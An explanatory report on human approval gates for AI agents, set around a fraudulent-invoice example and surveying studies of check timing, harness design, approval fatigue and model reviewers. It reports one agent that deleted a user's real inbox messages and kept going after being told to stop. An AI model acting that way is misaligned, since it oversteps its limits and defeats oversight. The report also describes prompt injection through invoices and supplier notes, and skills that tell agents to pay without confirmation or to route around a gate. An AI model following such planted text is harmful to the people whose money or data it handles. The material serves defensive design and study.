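### How errors compound

The last useful time for a check is just before the commit point. An earlier check may also be worthwhile, because an agent that makes a mistake at step two may base the next eight steps on it.

Suppose a run has ten steps, each with a 2% chance of going wrong. The chance that all ten go right is 0.98^10, or about 82%, so 18% of runs contain an error. If the only check comes at the end, the agent has to redo the faulty step and everything after it. Step *i* has to be redone if it or an earlier step went wrong, which has probability 1 − 0.98^*i*. These probabilities add up to an average of 1.04 redone steps per run.

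Another check after step five stops errors in the first half from spoiling the second. An average run then wastes about 0.58 steps, 0.29 in each half. The table compares this with a less reliable agent, assuming every check and repair is perfect.

| When a person checks | Wasted steps, 2% error rate | Wasted steps, 10% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| After step 10 only | 1.04 | 4.14 |
| After steps 5 and 10 | 0.58 | 2.63 |
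| After every step | 0.20 | 1.00 |

At the 2% error rate, the halfway check saves about 0.45 steps a run. If each step takes 20 seconds, that is 9 seconds, so a check that takes longer loses time overall. At a 10% error rate, the halfway check saves about 30 seconds. Imperfect checking reduces the benefit but doesn't remove it. If the halfway check caught only 80% of errors and the final check caught the rest, the agent with the 2% error rate would waste about 0.67 steps a run.

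### A model of when to check

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, used this trade-off to develop a method for scheduling checks. They first watched eight people use commercial agents for tasks such as planning a trip and editing an image. Seven were dissatisfied with checking only at the end. When a result was wrong, people usually looked through the steps from the beginning to find the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest. Zhou and colleagues call this pattern confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redo.

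Their model estimates the time from the last verified step to the end of the task for each possible position of the next check. In simplified form:

*time* = *confirm* + *P*(no error) × *finish* + Σ *P*(first error at step *m*) × (*diagnose* + *correct* + *redo* + *finish*)

Here *finish* is the shortest expected time to complete the rest of the task, and the sum covers every step at which the first error since the last check could have occurred. The method starts at the end of the task, where there is always a check, and works backwards. At each step it stores the best position for the next check, so it doesn't have to compare every possible schedule.

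The schedule puts more checks around steps with higher error rates. It spaces checks further apart when confirming takes longer, or when finding and redoing errors takes less time. In a simulated 16-step task, the schedule included a check at almost every step when each step had a 70% chance of being right, but only the final check when that chance was 99%.

Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedule with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played a cooking game. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps, and the schedule was based on an assumed 87.5% to 93% chance that each step would be right. Each person did all three tasks twice, once with intermediate checks and once with a check only at the end. Intermediate checks cut the average completion time by 13.54%, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds, and 39 of the participants (81%) preferred them.

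Intermediate checks cut the time taken by about 29% when the error came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. People spent more total time confirming, although each confirmation was 38% quicker because they had fewer steps to consider.

The 13.54% probably overstates the saving in normal use. Every trial in the comparison contained an error, but at the assumed accuracy rates about a third of runs would contain none. Extra checks only slow those runs down. The model also assumes that people recognise errors when they check, but the eight participants in the earlier study missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials.

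A bigger limitation for the invoice company is that the model accounts only for time. With a 99% reliable agent, it might schedule a single check at the end, after the money has been sent. Zhou and colleagues leave irreversible harm to future work and suggest mandatory checks for high-stakes actions. A designer could therefore first put gates before the serious commit points, then use the model to schedule checks among the steps the agent can redo.

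### Where developers intervene in practice

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents and found four kinds of oversight work.

- Prior control: developers set the agent's permissions and standing instructions. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete.
- Joint planning: they draft a plan with the agent, break the task into small parts, and sometimes write the hardest piece of code themselves.
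- Live monitoring: they watch the agent's log or reasoning as it works, and step in if it goes wrong.
- Later review: they read the code, run tests and ask for changes.

The developers talked most about later review and rarely monitored agents live. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that this was because the developers gave agents small tasks, which finished quickly and were easy to check afterwards. Rejecting an agent's work halfway through could also create more work. One developer said that agents didn't get back on track when redirected, which meant stopping the run, rewriting the prompt and starting again.

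Developers who reviewed later found it harder to understand code they hadn't written, and each time the agent fixed something, they felt they had to review everything again in case it had changed other parts. Some coped by treating the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done, or by accepting code because it passed its tests. Others skimmed the output for anything odd, or trusted the agent because they didn't know the subject well enough to judge.

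A developer who approves a plan and then reviews the plan again instead of the work never checks what the agent did, which weakens the case for plan approval. Relying on tests is more defensible because tests at least run the code, but several developers recognised that this works only if the tests are good.

The interviews show what oversight can involve, but not how common each kind is or how many errors it catches. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, when agents were less capable. The interviewer asked what people did before, during and after a run, which partly explains why the four kinds of oversight follow that order.

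### Three gates in a research pipeline

Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, ran an experiment comparing two versions of a pipeline in which AI agents produced social science papers from existing datasets. In one version, a researcher had to approve the research question, then the method for establishing cause and effect, and finally publication. This version used fixed code, which gives the same result each time, to prepare the data and calculate the estimates. In the other version, the AI wrote that code and the pipeline ran without human approval. Both versions used the same model, and the agents they had in common received the same prompts.

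The main experiment had 200 runs, split equally between the two versions and across four datasets. Three expert reviewers judged whether each study was feasible, whether its causal method was credible, and whether its conclusions matched its results. They found critical failures in 72% of runs without the gates and fixed code, and in 16% of runs with them. The gap was widest for a little-used dataset of population registers from Qing-dynasty China, where the rates were 88% without them and 16% with them.

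These figures don't isolate the effect of the gates, because the two versions also differed in who wrote the code. A further 80 runs on two of the datasets, 20 for each combination of the two changes, separated their effects.

| | Human gates | No human gates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 4 failures (20%) | 7 failures (35%) |
| AI-written code | 9 failures (45%) | 14 failures (70%) |

Across both kinds of code, 13 of 40 runs failed with gates and 21 of 40 failed without them. Across runs with and without gates, 11 of 40 failed with fixed code and 23 of 40 failed with AI-written code. Both changes seem to help, and fixed code may help more, but the groups are small. With fixed code, the groups with and without gates differed by only three failures in 20 runs each, which could easily be chance.

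The definition of failure also favours the gates. Zhu and colleagues counted a run as a success if a researcher refused to publish a flawed study, because the pipeline had contained the error. That makes sense if the aim is to keep bad research from being published, but a run could count as a success without producing good research. In the version with gates, 35 of 100 runs failed the test of causal credibility, but only 16 of the 100 counted as failures. At least 19 runs with a weak causal method were therefore not counted as failures, presumably because a researcher stopped them. The pass rate on causal credibility alone rose from 31% to 65%, a substantial improvement but smaller than the headline result suggests.

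The experiment used one model, and Zhu and colleagues did not measure how long the researchers spent at the gates or what they paid attention to. A company therefore can't work out from this experiment how much reviewing it would need to get similar results.

One run shows how a late gate can still work. The AI proposed to study whether a Chinese rural health insurance scheme reduced inflammation by comparing rural and urban people before and after the scheme began. The question passed the first gate. A diagnostic test then showed that the two groups were already diverging before the scheme started, so the comparison couldn't support a causal claim. Early drafts understated this problem, but later reviews treated it as a serious flaw, and the researcher refused publication at the last gate. This gate came before the commit point, since nobody had yet published the claim. A typical run took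 20 to 25 minutes and cost at most about $1.50 in model fees, so refusing at the end wasted little besides the researcher's time.

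## How an approval gate works

An approval gate blocks an action until a person decides whether to allow it. The model inside an agent only produces text, which may include a tool call, a structured request such as "pay invoice 1187, $500, to the account ending 4471". Ordinary software around the model, often called the harness, reads the request and runs the tool. The harness enforces the gate by holding the request until a clerk decides, so the payment can't go out before then, whatever else the model writes.

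### One payment, step by step

Suppose the agent proposes to pay the fraudster's $500 invoice. The agent can pay without human approval only if the amount is under $1,000 and the company has paid the same account before.

1. The agent proposes the payment as a tool call, with the supplier, amount and account number as its arguments.
2. The harness intercepts the call before it reaches the payment tool.
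3. The harness checks the call against the company's rules. The account is new, so a clerk has to decide.
4. The harness saves the state of the run, including the conversation so far and the waiting call. The program can then shut down.
5. The clerk receives a request showing the invoice and the old and new account numbers.
6. She answers.
7. The harness loads the saved state, carries out her decision and gives the agent the result, and the run continues.

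The harness should fill in the approver's screen from the tool call's arguments and the company's records. If the agent wrote the summary instead, hidden text in a document it processed, such as an invoice, could influence what the approver reads.

LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, documents four ways a reviewer can answer a proposed tool call: approve it, edit its arguments, reject it with feedback, or respond, which means supplying the tool's result herself. Responding is meant for tools that ask a person a question. LangChain warns against using it to refuse an action, because the agent receives the message as a successful result. If a reviewer responded to a payment request with "I'll look into it", the agent might record the invoice as paid. LangChain also advises keeping edits small, since a heavily changed call may lead the model to reevaluate its approach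 and run the tool more than once.

None of these answers quite suits the fraudster's invoice, because the payment should wait until someone has phoned the supplier on a number the company already has. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a longer list of answers, which includes deferring an action until a condition holds, escalating it to a person and narrowing what the agent may do.

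In outline, the gate works like this:

```
when the agent proposes a call:
    if a deny rule matches: tell the agent "refused"
    else if an allow rule matches and no ask rule does: run the call
    else:
        save the run and a request (ID, exact call, facts shown, deadline)
        notify the clerk and stop

when an answer arrives for a request:
    if this person may not approve, or the request is closed: ignore it
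    close the request
    if the answer is "edit": replace the call with the edited one
    if the answer is "approve" or "edit":
        if a deny rule matches or the facts have changed: result = "refused"
        else: result = run the call, using the request's ID as its key
    if the answer is "reject": result = "refused", with the reason
    if the answer is "respond": result = the person's message
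    load the run and give the agent the result

when the deadline passes: treat it as "reject"
```

### Why deny rules come first

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a gate that checks deny rules first, then allow rules, and sends any action that matches neither to a person. The order matters when an action matches more than one rule. Suppose the company allows all payments under $1,000 but also has the earlier rule against paying any account added in the past week. The fraudster's invoice matches both rules, so a gate that checked the allow rule first would pay it, and the company would lose $500. When the gate checks the deny rule first, the worst outcome is a late payment to an honest supplier.

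Giving deny rules priority also makes the rules easier to maintain. Someone who adds a deny rule after a fraud can rely on it without reading every allow rule. Clerks also can't approve a denied payment in a hurry, because it never reaches them.

A weakness of Huang and Zhou's order is that a broad allow rule can let through actions the company wanted someone to check, because people see only the actions that the allow rules don't cover. If the company allows payments under $1,000 but also wants a clerk to check payments to new accounts, a $500 payment to a new account goes out unchecked. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, avoids this by applying the most restrictive rule that matches, so "ask" overrides "allow". The outline above does the same.

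Yan's gate is a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and its tools. It uses a model to label each tool by its consequences, such as spending money or deleting something, and applies the user's rules to those labels. If no rule applies, or if the labelling fails or is uncertain, the gate prompts the user. This is a sensible default, but it doesn't help when the model mislabels a tool with high confidence. On 100 tools that the model hadn't seen, its main label matched the human annotators' for 90%, and its full set of action labels matched exactly for 69%. Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so ordinary tools may be easier to label. Still, a company with a dozen tools could label them by hand and check the labels.

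### When the approved action is not the one that runs

An approval should cover one exact action. OpenAI's guide *Human-in-the-loop* describes how approvals work in its Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents. The developer marks the tools that need approval, and each approval applies only to the ID of a single call unless the reviewer extends it. By default, then, an agent can't use the approval of one $500 payment to make another.

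An ID doesn't protect details that the call leaves out. If the call said only "pay invoice 1187", the payment tool would look up the account number when it ran. If a clerk approved the payment at ten o'clock and the tool ran at noon, she would in effect have approved whatever account number was in the record by then. The call should therefore include the amount and the account number, and the harness should compare the call it is about to run with the one she saw.

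Approval gates are harder to apply to agents that operate a screen, because these agents move a pointer and click instead of calling a tool named "pay". In the Agents SDK, one approval can cover a batch of such actions, such as a move followed by a click. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single click can confirm a destructive operation, and that a short delay can cause a time-of-check/time-of-use failure. In this kind of failure, something is true when the system checks it but false when the system acts on it. For example, a window might open under the pointer after the clerk has approved the click.

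Facts outside the call can change too. While the clerk is at lunch, a colleague may pay the same invoice by hand, or the supplier may withdraw it. LangChain tells developers to read such facts again after a long pause, before the action runs. If anything the clerk relied on has changed, the harness should send the call back to her for approval. The facts could still change between this check and the payment, unless the payment system does both in a single operation.

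Checking the rules again can also let a rejected call run. LangChain's review layer lets a developer write a condition for when a call needs a person's review, and it evaluates that condition again when the run resumes. If the condition no longer holds, the tool runs regardless of the reviewer's answer. Suppose the condition is that the supplier's account number changed within the past seven days. The number changes on a Monday, the agent proposes the payment that afternoon, and the clerk rejects it on Tuesday of the following week. By then the change is eight days old, so the condition no longer holds and the payment goes to the fraudster despite the rejection.

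LangChain documents this behaviour and requires the condition to give the same result each time. The developer could meet that requirement by counting the seven days back from the date of the agent's proposal. But the design is still risky, because a mistake in the condition lets a refused payment go through. In the outline above, the second check can only turn an approval into a refusal.

### Resuming without paying twice

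LangGraph, LangChain's framework for agents, organises a run as a graph of steps. A step pauses by calling a function named "interrupt", which also saves the state. When a person responds, LangGraph restarts that step from the beginning. Anything the step did before the pause happens again, so a step that emails a supplier and then asks a clerk a question will send the email twice.

Asking repeated questions within one step multiplies the effect. Suppose a single step emails the supplier, asks the clerk for a cost code, and loops back to the email if the code is invalid. If the clerk enters two invalid codes and then a valid one, the supplier receives nine emails: one before the first pause, then two, three and three, because the step replays the earlier rounds each time it resumes. LangChain advises developers to ask only once in each step and to return to the step if the answer is invalid.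 It also advises putting actions with outside effects after the pause or in a separate step.

A payment could still go out twice if the program crashes after the bank accepts it but before the harness records it, because a retry would send the money again. The usual remedy is for the harness to attach a unique key to the payment, such as the request's ID. The payment system ignores a second payment with the same key, so the harness can retry safely.

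Some companies already have a separate approval system. For these cases, LangChain recommends that the agent's program treat a resumption only as a sign that the person has come back, and look up the decision in the approval system. If the decision is still pending, the program pauses again without submitting a second request. This is also more secure, because if the message that resumes a run also carried the approval, anyone able to send it could approve the action, including an agent with access to the same interface.

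### Late answers and several requests at once

A LangGraph interrupt waits indefinitely. Cloudflare, which hosts agents for developers, offers approvals that can wait for months or years, or expire at a time the developer sets. A long wait uses little computing because the saved run sits in a database, but the supplier remains unpaid. The company therefore needs to set a deadline and decide what happens if nobody has responded by then.

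If the clerk hasn't answered by the deadline, the harness should refuse the request, as Temporal's example agent does, because sending the payment without her approval would put her on the loop. Refusal can lead to a late fee or a missed discount, so the harness could remind her or pass the request to a colleague well before the deadline.

Developers may also change the agent during a long wait, and the paused run may then not load correctly into the new version. OpenAI recommends storing a version number with the saved run and keeping the old version of the toolkit installed beside the new one. It also warns that the saved state includes the application's own data, so any passwords in that data will be stored with the paused run.

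An agent may propose several actions in one turn. By default, LangChain's review layer collects them into one request and matches the reviewer's decisions to the actions by position. Suppose an agent proposes a payment to a fraudster and then a legitimate payment, but the clerk's screen sorts them by supplier name and shows the legitimate one first. The clerk approves the first and rejects the second. If the screen returns her decisions in the order displayed, the company pays the fraudster and rejects the legitimate payment.

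LangChain now recommends a newer mode for new agents, in which each call has its own request and the reviewer's software returns each answer with that request's ID. But if the software sends several answers together and one is invalid, the tools for the other answers can run while their requests still appear pending. A clerk who answers those requests again runs the tools twice. LangChain suggests validating the answers first or sending them one at a time. A payment key would also prevent the second payment.

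### Permissions that are too broad

A clerk who approves the same kind of payment all day will want to stop being asked. OpenAI's toolkit lets her reviewing software approve a tool for the rest of a run, even if the run pauses and resumes later. This permission covers every use of the tool, so if she grants it when approving a $40 payment to a stationery shop, a later $40,000 payment to an unfamiliar account in the same run would also go through without her review.

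A reusable permission should therefore have explicit limits. The clerk could allow payments to this supplier, at this account number, up to $100, until the end of the month. Yan describes Conleash, a system that reuses an approval only within stated limits on the tool and its arguments. Narrow limits lead to more prompts, but they keep what the clerk permits close to what she has seen.

Software that proposes a general rule based on a person's single decision can get the rule wrong. Yan cites tests of one such system, Janus, in which a rule that suited one case did not always fit a later one. People may also be reluctant to settle matters in advance. In Yan's own experiment, people without a software background wrote standing rules for a simulated agent and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Even so, they received fewer prompts than people who approved every action, averaging 10.9 compared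 with 18.

### How current designs differ

The main frameworks all let a person stop a tool call, but they differ in what triggers the pause and which program runs the approved action.

| Design | What triggers the pause | What the person can answer | What runs the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph interrupt | A line in the developer's code | Any data; the review layer offers approve, edit, reject and respond | The resumed step |
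| OpenAI Agents SDK | A setting on the tool | Approve or reject, once or for the rest of the run | The toolkit |
| Bedrock user confirmation | A setting on the action | Confirm or deny | Bedrock's agent |
| Bedrock return of control | A call to an action that the developer has set up this way | Whatever the company's application offers | The company's application |
| Operator confirmation | The model's judgement | Confirm or decline | The agent, through a browser |

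LangGraph also has fixed breakpoints, which pause a run before or after a chosen step. LangChain now recommends them only for debugging and tells developers to use interrupts for human review. It also plans to make one request per call the default in the next major release of its review layer.

Amazon Bedrock is a service from AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, for building on AI models. Developers using it can turn on confirmation for chosen actions, which the agent can't run until the user confirms. AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function* presents confirmation as a defence against prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions contained in text it reads. For instance, an invoice could contain an instruction to pay at once.

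Return of control sends the details of the call to the company's own application. AWS News' *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* (2025) describes it as the more advanced option because users can change the parameters and add context. The company's application can also make the payment itself, without giving the agent the bank credentials.

Both mechanisms belong to a product that AWS has stopped developing. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode*, the service closed to new customers on July 30, 2026, but existing agents still run and AWS has set no end date. The replacement, AgentCore, offers "inline function tools". When the agent calls one, the harness pauses and passes the call to the company's application, which deals with the user and returns a result. AWS lists this as the equivalent of return of control but lists no separate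 equivalent for the yes-or-no confirmation, so a company that migrates would probably build that question into its own application. A company can also put the approval outside the agent, since AWS lets customers combine AgentCore agents with human approval steps in Step Functions, its workflow service.

OpenAI's Operator, an agent released in January 2025 that used websites through a browser, asked the user for confirmation before consequential steps such as placing an order. On sensitive sites such as email, a watch mode paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the page. Operator also refused some tasks, including bank transfers. OpenAI moved Operator's abilities into ChatGPT agent in July 2025 and later retired the separate product.

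Of these safeguards, only watch mode resembles an enforced control, and it puts the user on the loop. It can detect whether the page is open and whether she has recently used the mouse, but not whether she is paying attention. The confirmations depended on the model identifying consequential steps. A harness can easily gate a tool named "pay invoice", but it can't easily detect which of a hundred clicks will buy something.

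### When the gate is only an instruction

Many agents have no gate in the harness, only an instruction to check first. Yan describes a 2026 incident in which a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox. She told it to stop, but it carried on. Yan concludes that an instruction in plain language is not necessarily an enforced limit.

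An instruction to ask first is only part of the text the model processes, and the model may not follow it. In a long run, software may drop the instruction when it shortens the conversation. The model may also fail to follow a message telling it to stop if that message arrives only as text. If the harness had held every delete call until the researcher approved it, ignoring her instruction would not have let the agent delete anything. To stop the run, she would have needed a control that ended the program or withdrew its access to her email.

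A contributor on re:Post, AWS's help forum, makes the same distinction for Bedrock. Developers commonly start by telling the agent to check with the user, but Bedrock's user confirmation and return of control features reliably intercept the call.

Other text can also cancel an instruction to ask for approval. Agents increasingly load "skills", reusable packages of instructions that people share and copy. Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, examined 1.53 million English-language skills from public code repositories. They searched for phrases about oversight, such as "without asking", labelled about 2,100 of the matching passages by hand, and trained a classifier on those to label the rest.

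The study found that 5.8% of the skills, about 88,000, contained at least one instruction that loosened human oversight, and 16.9% contained at least one that tightened it. Some loosening instructions told the agent to proceed without confirmation or not to stop between tasks. The most common kind told it to use a command option that suppresses prompts or overrides a check. In the sample labelled by hand, 70.1% of loosening instructions applied unconditionally rather than only in certain settings, such as automated tests.

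The 5.8% figure is probably too low. The classifier found only 61% of the loosening instructions in a test set, and Sanko and Tian estimate that their search phrases captured about a third of all such instructions, though this estimate is very uncertain. Most of the instructions seem meant for convenience, not harm. The study examined only the contents of skills, so it can't show how many actions agents took without approval because of these instructions.

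Screening skills before use catches only some of the instructions that loosen oversight. Sanko and Tian tested two open-source scanners, and the better one caught 46%. The scanners look mainly for malicious content, and they often flagged instructions that tightened oversight, such as "do not auto-approve". When Sanko and Tian instead asked the model behind the scanners' analysis about oversight, it caught 61%, with far fewer false alarms. Reviewing the most widely copied text by hand may also be practical, since 960 distinct loosening instructions accounted for half of all occurrences.

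A skill containing the instruction "pay without confirmation" can remove a gate that exists only as an instruction. It can't remove a gate built into the harness, but it can still lead the agent to bypass it. Suppose a company puts a gate on its payment tool but also lets the agent run commands on a computer that stores the bank password. A skill could include instructions to pay urgent invoices with the bank's command-line program, using an option that answers "yes" to every prompt, so the payment would never pass through the gate. To prevent this, the company should keep the password where only the gated tool can use it. It can test this by loading a skill with instructions to pay without asking and checking whether a test payment still stops for approval.

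## Whether approvers catch harmful actions

An approval gate makes an agent wait for a person, but the person may still approve something harmful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on how often this happens. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a custom test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Even if the tester approved the request, nothing dangerous ran.

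The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic gave the same commands to a model reviewer, a second AI model that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a human approver. It stopped 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to calculate how many commands both stopped and how many neither did.

| | Model blocked it | Model allowed it |
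|---|---|---|
| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers would have added little as a second check behind the model. They stopped only 6 of the 116 commands it missed, so requiring approval from both for every command would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The sample is large enough that chance is a minor worry (the 95% confidence interval for 13.6% runs from about 12% to 16%), but the study's design matters more. Anthropic sells the product and published the result to support a change that makes it interrupt users less. The testers also had no stake in the code. Developers whose own databases are at risk might read more carefully, although the testers may also have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated.

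Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate for the testers or the model, so the catch rates can't show which was the better reviewer overall. Still, developers working on their own code would have to catch harmful actions at more than six times the testers' rate to match the model. The testers' 13.6% catch rate may not carry over to other workplaces, but it would be surprising if better conditions closed the whole gap.

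### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention as a person answers many similar approval requests. In Anthropic's experiment, testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the model's blocking rate stayed flat.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this decline comes from comparing different people. Some of it may reflect who got as far as the fiftieth request, since testers who clicked through quickly would have reached it sooner. Fatigue also can't explain all the misses, because testers who had answered few requests still missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. Some testers may not have understood what the command would do, or may not have expected an agent to propose anything dangerous.

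Anthropic's usage data support the same conclusion less strongly. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it shows them. The approval rate alone proves little, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if one in a hundred were harmful. The higher rejection rate for plans suggests that users do engage with some of what they're shown. But developers may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch harmful plans.

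Many users have stopped reading requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval, and nearly all of those users had a rule broad enough to allow practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, covering confirmed harm, demonstrated attacks and unexploited weaknesses. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request didn't show what the command would do to their files (some reports involved both). Requests can therefore be uninformative as well as too numerous. Approving "python3 setup.py", for example, authorises whatever code is in that file. The reports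 can't show how often review fails, because people rarely post about the commands they stopped.

Fatigue also makes a person's past approvals a poor guide to what she wants. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences. A clerk who approves forty payments in a row may have stopped checking them, and software that then offers to approve the next forty for her may make that lapse permanent.

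### Careful people approve carelessly too

Choosing careful people may not solve the problem. Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers suggests that care in one task doesn't reliably carry over to another. Of the 105 developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 64 (61%) also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% said the same, a difference that was not statistically significant.

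The developers most often skipped close review when letting agents use the internet and outside services, which 36% often approved this way. The lowest share, for reading passwords and other sensitive files, was still 21%. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Among them, 70% often did so for some type of action, compared with 43% of the rest. People who use agents more may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, but the association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

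These are self-reports from a sample that doesn't represent developers in general. Approving without close review can also be sensible if the agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage. Developers who read the line-by-line changes to their code were less likely to approve destructive commands, access to sensitive data or changes to live systems without checking them closely. Reading the changes gives a reviewer something concrete to check, which a command alone often doesn't.

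### Approving everyday actions

People did much better in Yan's experiment. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of email, calendar tasks and an airport trip. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 went beyond them, which Yan calls overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants decided on every action themselves, decided only on those a model passed to them, or wrote standing rules in advance.

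| | Person approves every action | Model reviews first | Person's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After adjustment, people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people asked to approve every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than people with a model reviewer (3.2 to 25.8), but that gap was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

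The table doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic, even though people alone did slightly better than people with a model, because Yan's model could only allow an action or pass it to the participant, not block it. The model passed on all seven overreach actions, and participants approved 46.1% of them, so the 53.9% measures people's decisions, just as the 59.6% does. If the model had blocked everything it passed on, it would have stopped all the overreach, along with 3 of the 11 necessary actions.

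Yan's participants also had an easier job than Anthropic's testers. They read plain descriptions of familiar actions rather than shell commands. More than a third of the actions were unwanted, so participants soon had reason to look for them, and the study took only about 11 minutes. But some of what Yan counts as overreach may have been welcome. Among people who were asked to approve each action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight. Without that action, their blocking rate would have been 68%.

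The poor result for people's own rules came mostly from approvals. Participants approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, and a rule allowed each of the other 15. Yan can't say why these participants approved so many actions. They were asked only about actions that their own "ask" rules covered, so their mix of requests differed from that of the other groups. But 17 of the 35 approved at least one action that they had earlier said the assistant should never take. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, so a company can't use that feeling as evidence that its approvals work.

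### Fewer requests, and clearer ones

Yan's results show no sign that people make better decisions when they get fewer requests, as they should if fatigue is the main cause of bad approvals. People with the model reviewer answered 10 requests instead of 18 and approved slightly more of the overreach, though the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Eighteen requests may also be too few to tire anyone, so cutting several hundred a day to twenty could still help.

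Zhong and colleagues propose replacing most approval requests with a single review at the end. Their filesystem, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them. It interrupts only for access to sensitive files, because nobody can undo the leak of a password. On 112 routine tasks, it needed fewer interactions with the user, and the agent succeeded as often as before. These results don't show how many harmful changes users would notice in a long list at the end of a session.

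The content of a request makes a clearer difference. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to the invoice company's work. A user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer knows what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

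Eighty volunteers each judged 12 such requests, half of them malicious, on one of four screens.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
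| The same facts, with a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The reviewer read in the consequence statement that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would send it to the auditor. She had to decide for herself whether the user's instructions allowed this.

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The benefit of stating the consequence of those facts is uncertain. The statement did better than the full log by an adjusted 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point improvement to a 3.8-point deterioration. The statement made no difference to violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests on each screen.

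People also took about twice as long with the better screens as with the short description, and they refused more legitimate requests. Half of all requests were malicious, which gave the volunteers good reason to stay alert. A better screen alone is no reason to expect that a clerk who sees one bad invoice in a hundred will stop three-quarters of the bad ones.

Hossain and colleagues also let the software behind the consequence screen block actions itself. With blocking, one agent carried out an unauthorised action in 6 of 120 malicious runs, down from 52, and completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks, down from 104. The researchers wrote the test cases, and the software had a complete record of what the agent did. Even so, software that can work out a consequence well enough to warn a person can sometimes block the action without asking anyone.

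### How Claude Code's model reviewer works

Anthropic's model reviewer, auto mode, puts each action through up to three tiers, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026).

- Tier 1 allows tools that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, and anything covered by the user's own narrow rules. Auto mode suspends rules that would allow practically any command, because the reviewer would otherwise never receive the riskiest ones.
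- Tier 2 allows edits to files inside the project, since the user can inspect and reverse them with version control.
- Tier 3 sends everything else to the model reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

The model reviewer checks an action in up to two stages. It first gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block if in doubt. If the answer is "allow", the action runs. Otherwise, the model reasons through the same material before making a final decision. The second stage is slower, so this design reserves it for the few actions that need it.

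The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't argue for a bad action. Removing the results keeps hostile text in web pages and files from reaching the reviewer. A separate check scans the results before the agent reads them. But without this information, the reviewer may lack a relevant fact. If an agent cancels job "abc123", the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it.

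When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block. After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the agent is running without a user interface, there is nobody to ask, so the program stops.

### How often the model reviewer is wrong

Anthropic's March tests used three sets of actions, and they show what the second stage gains and loses.

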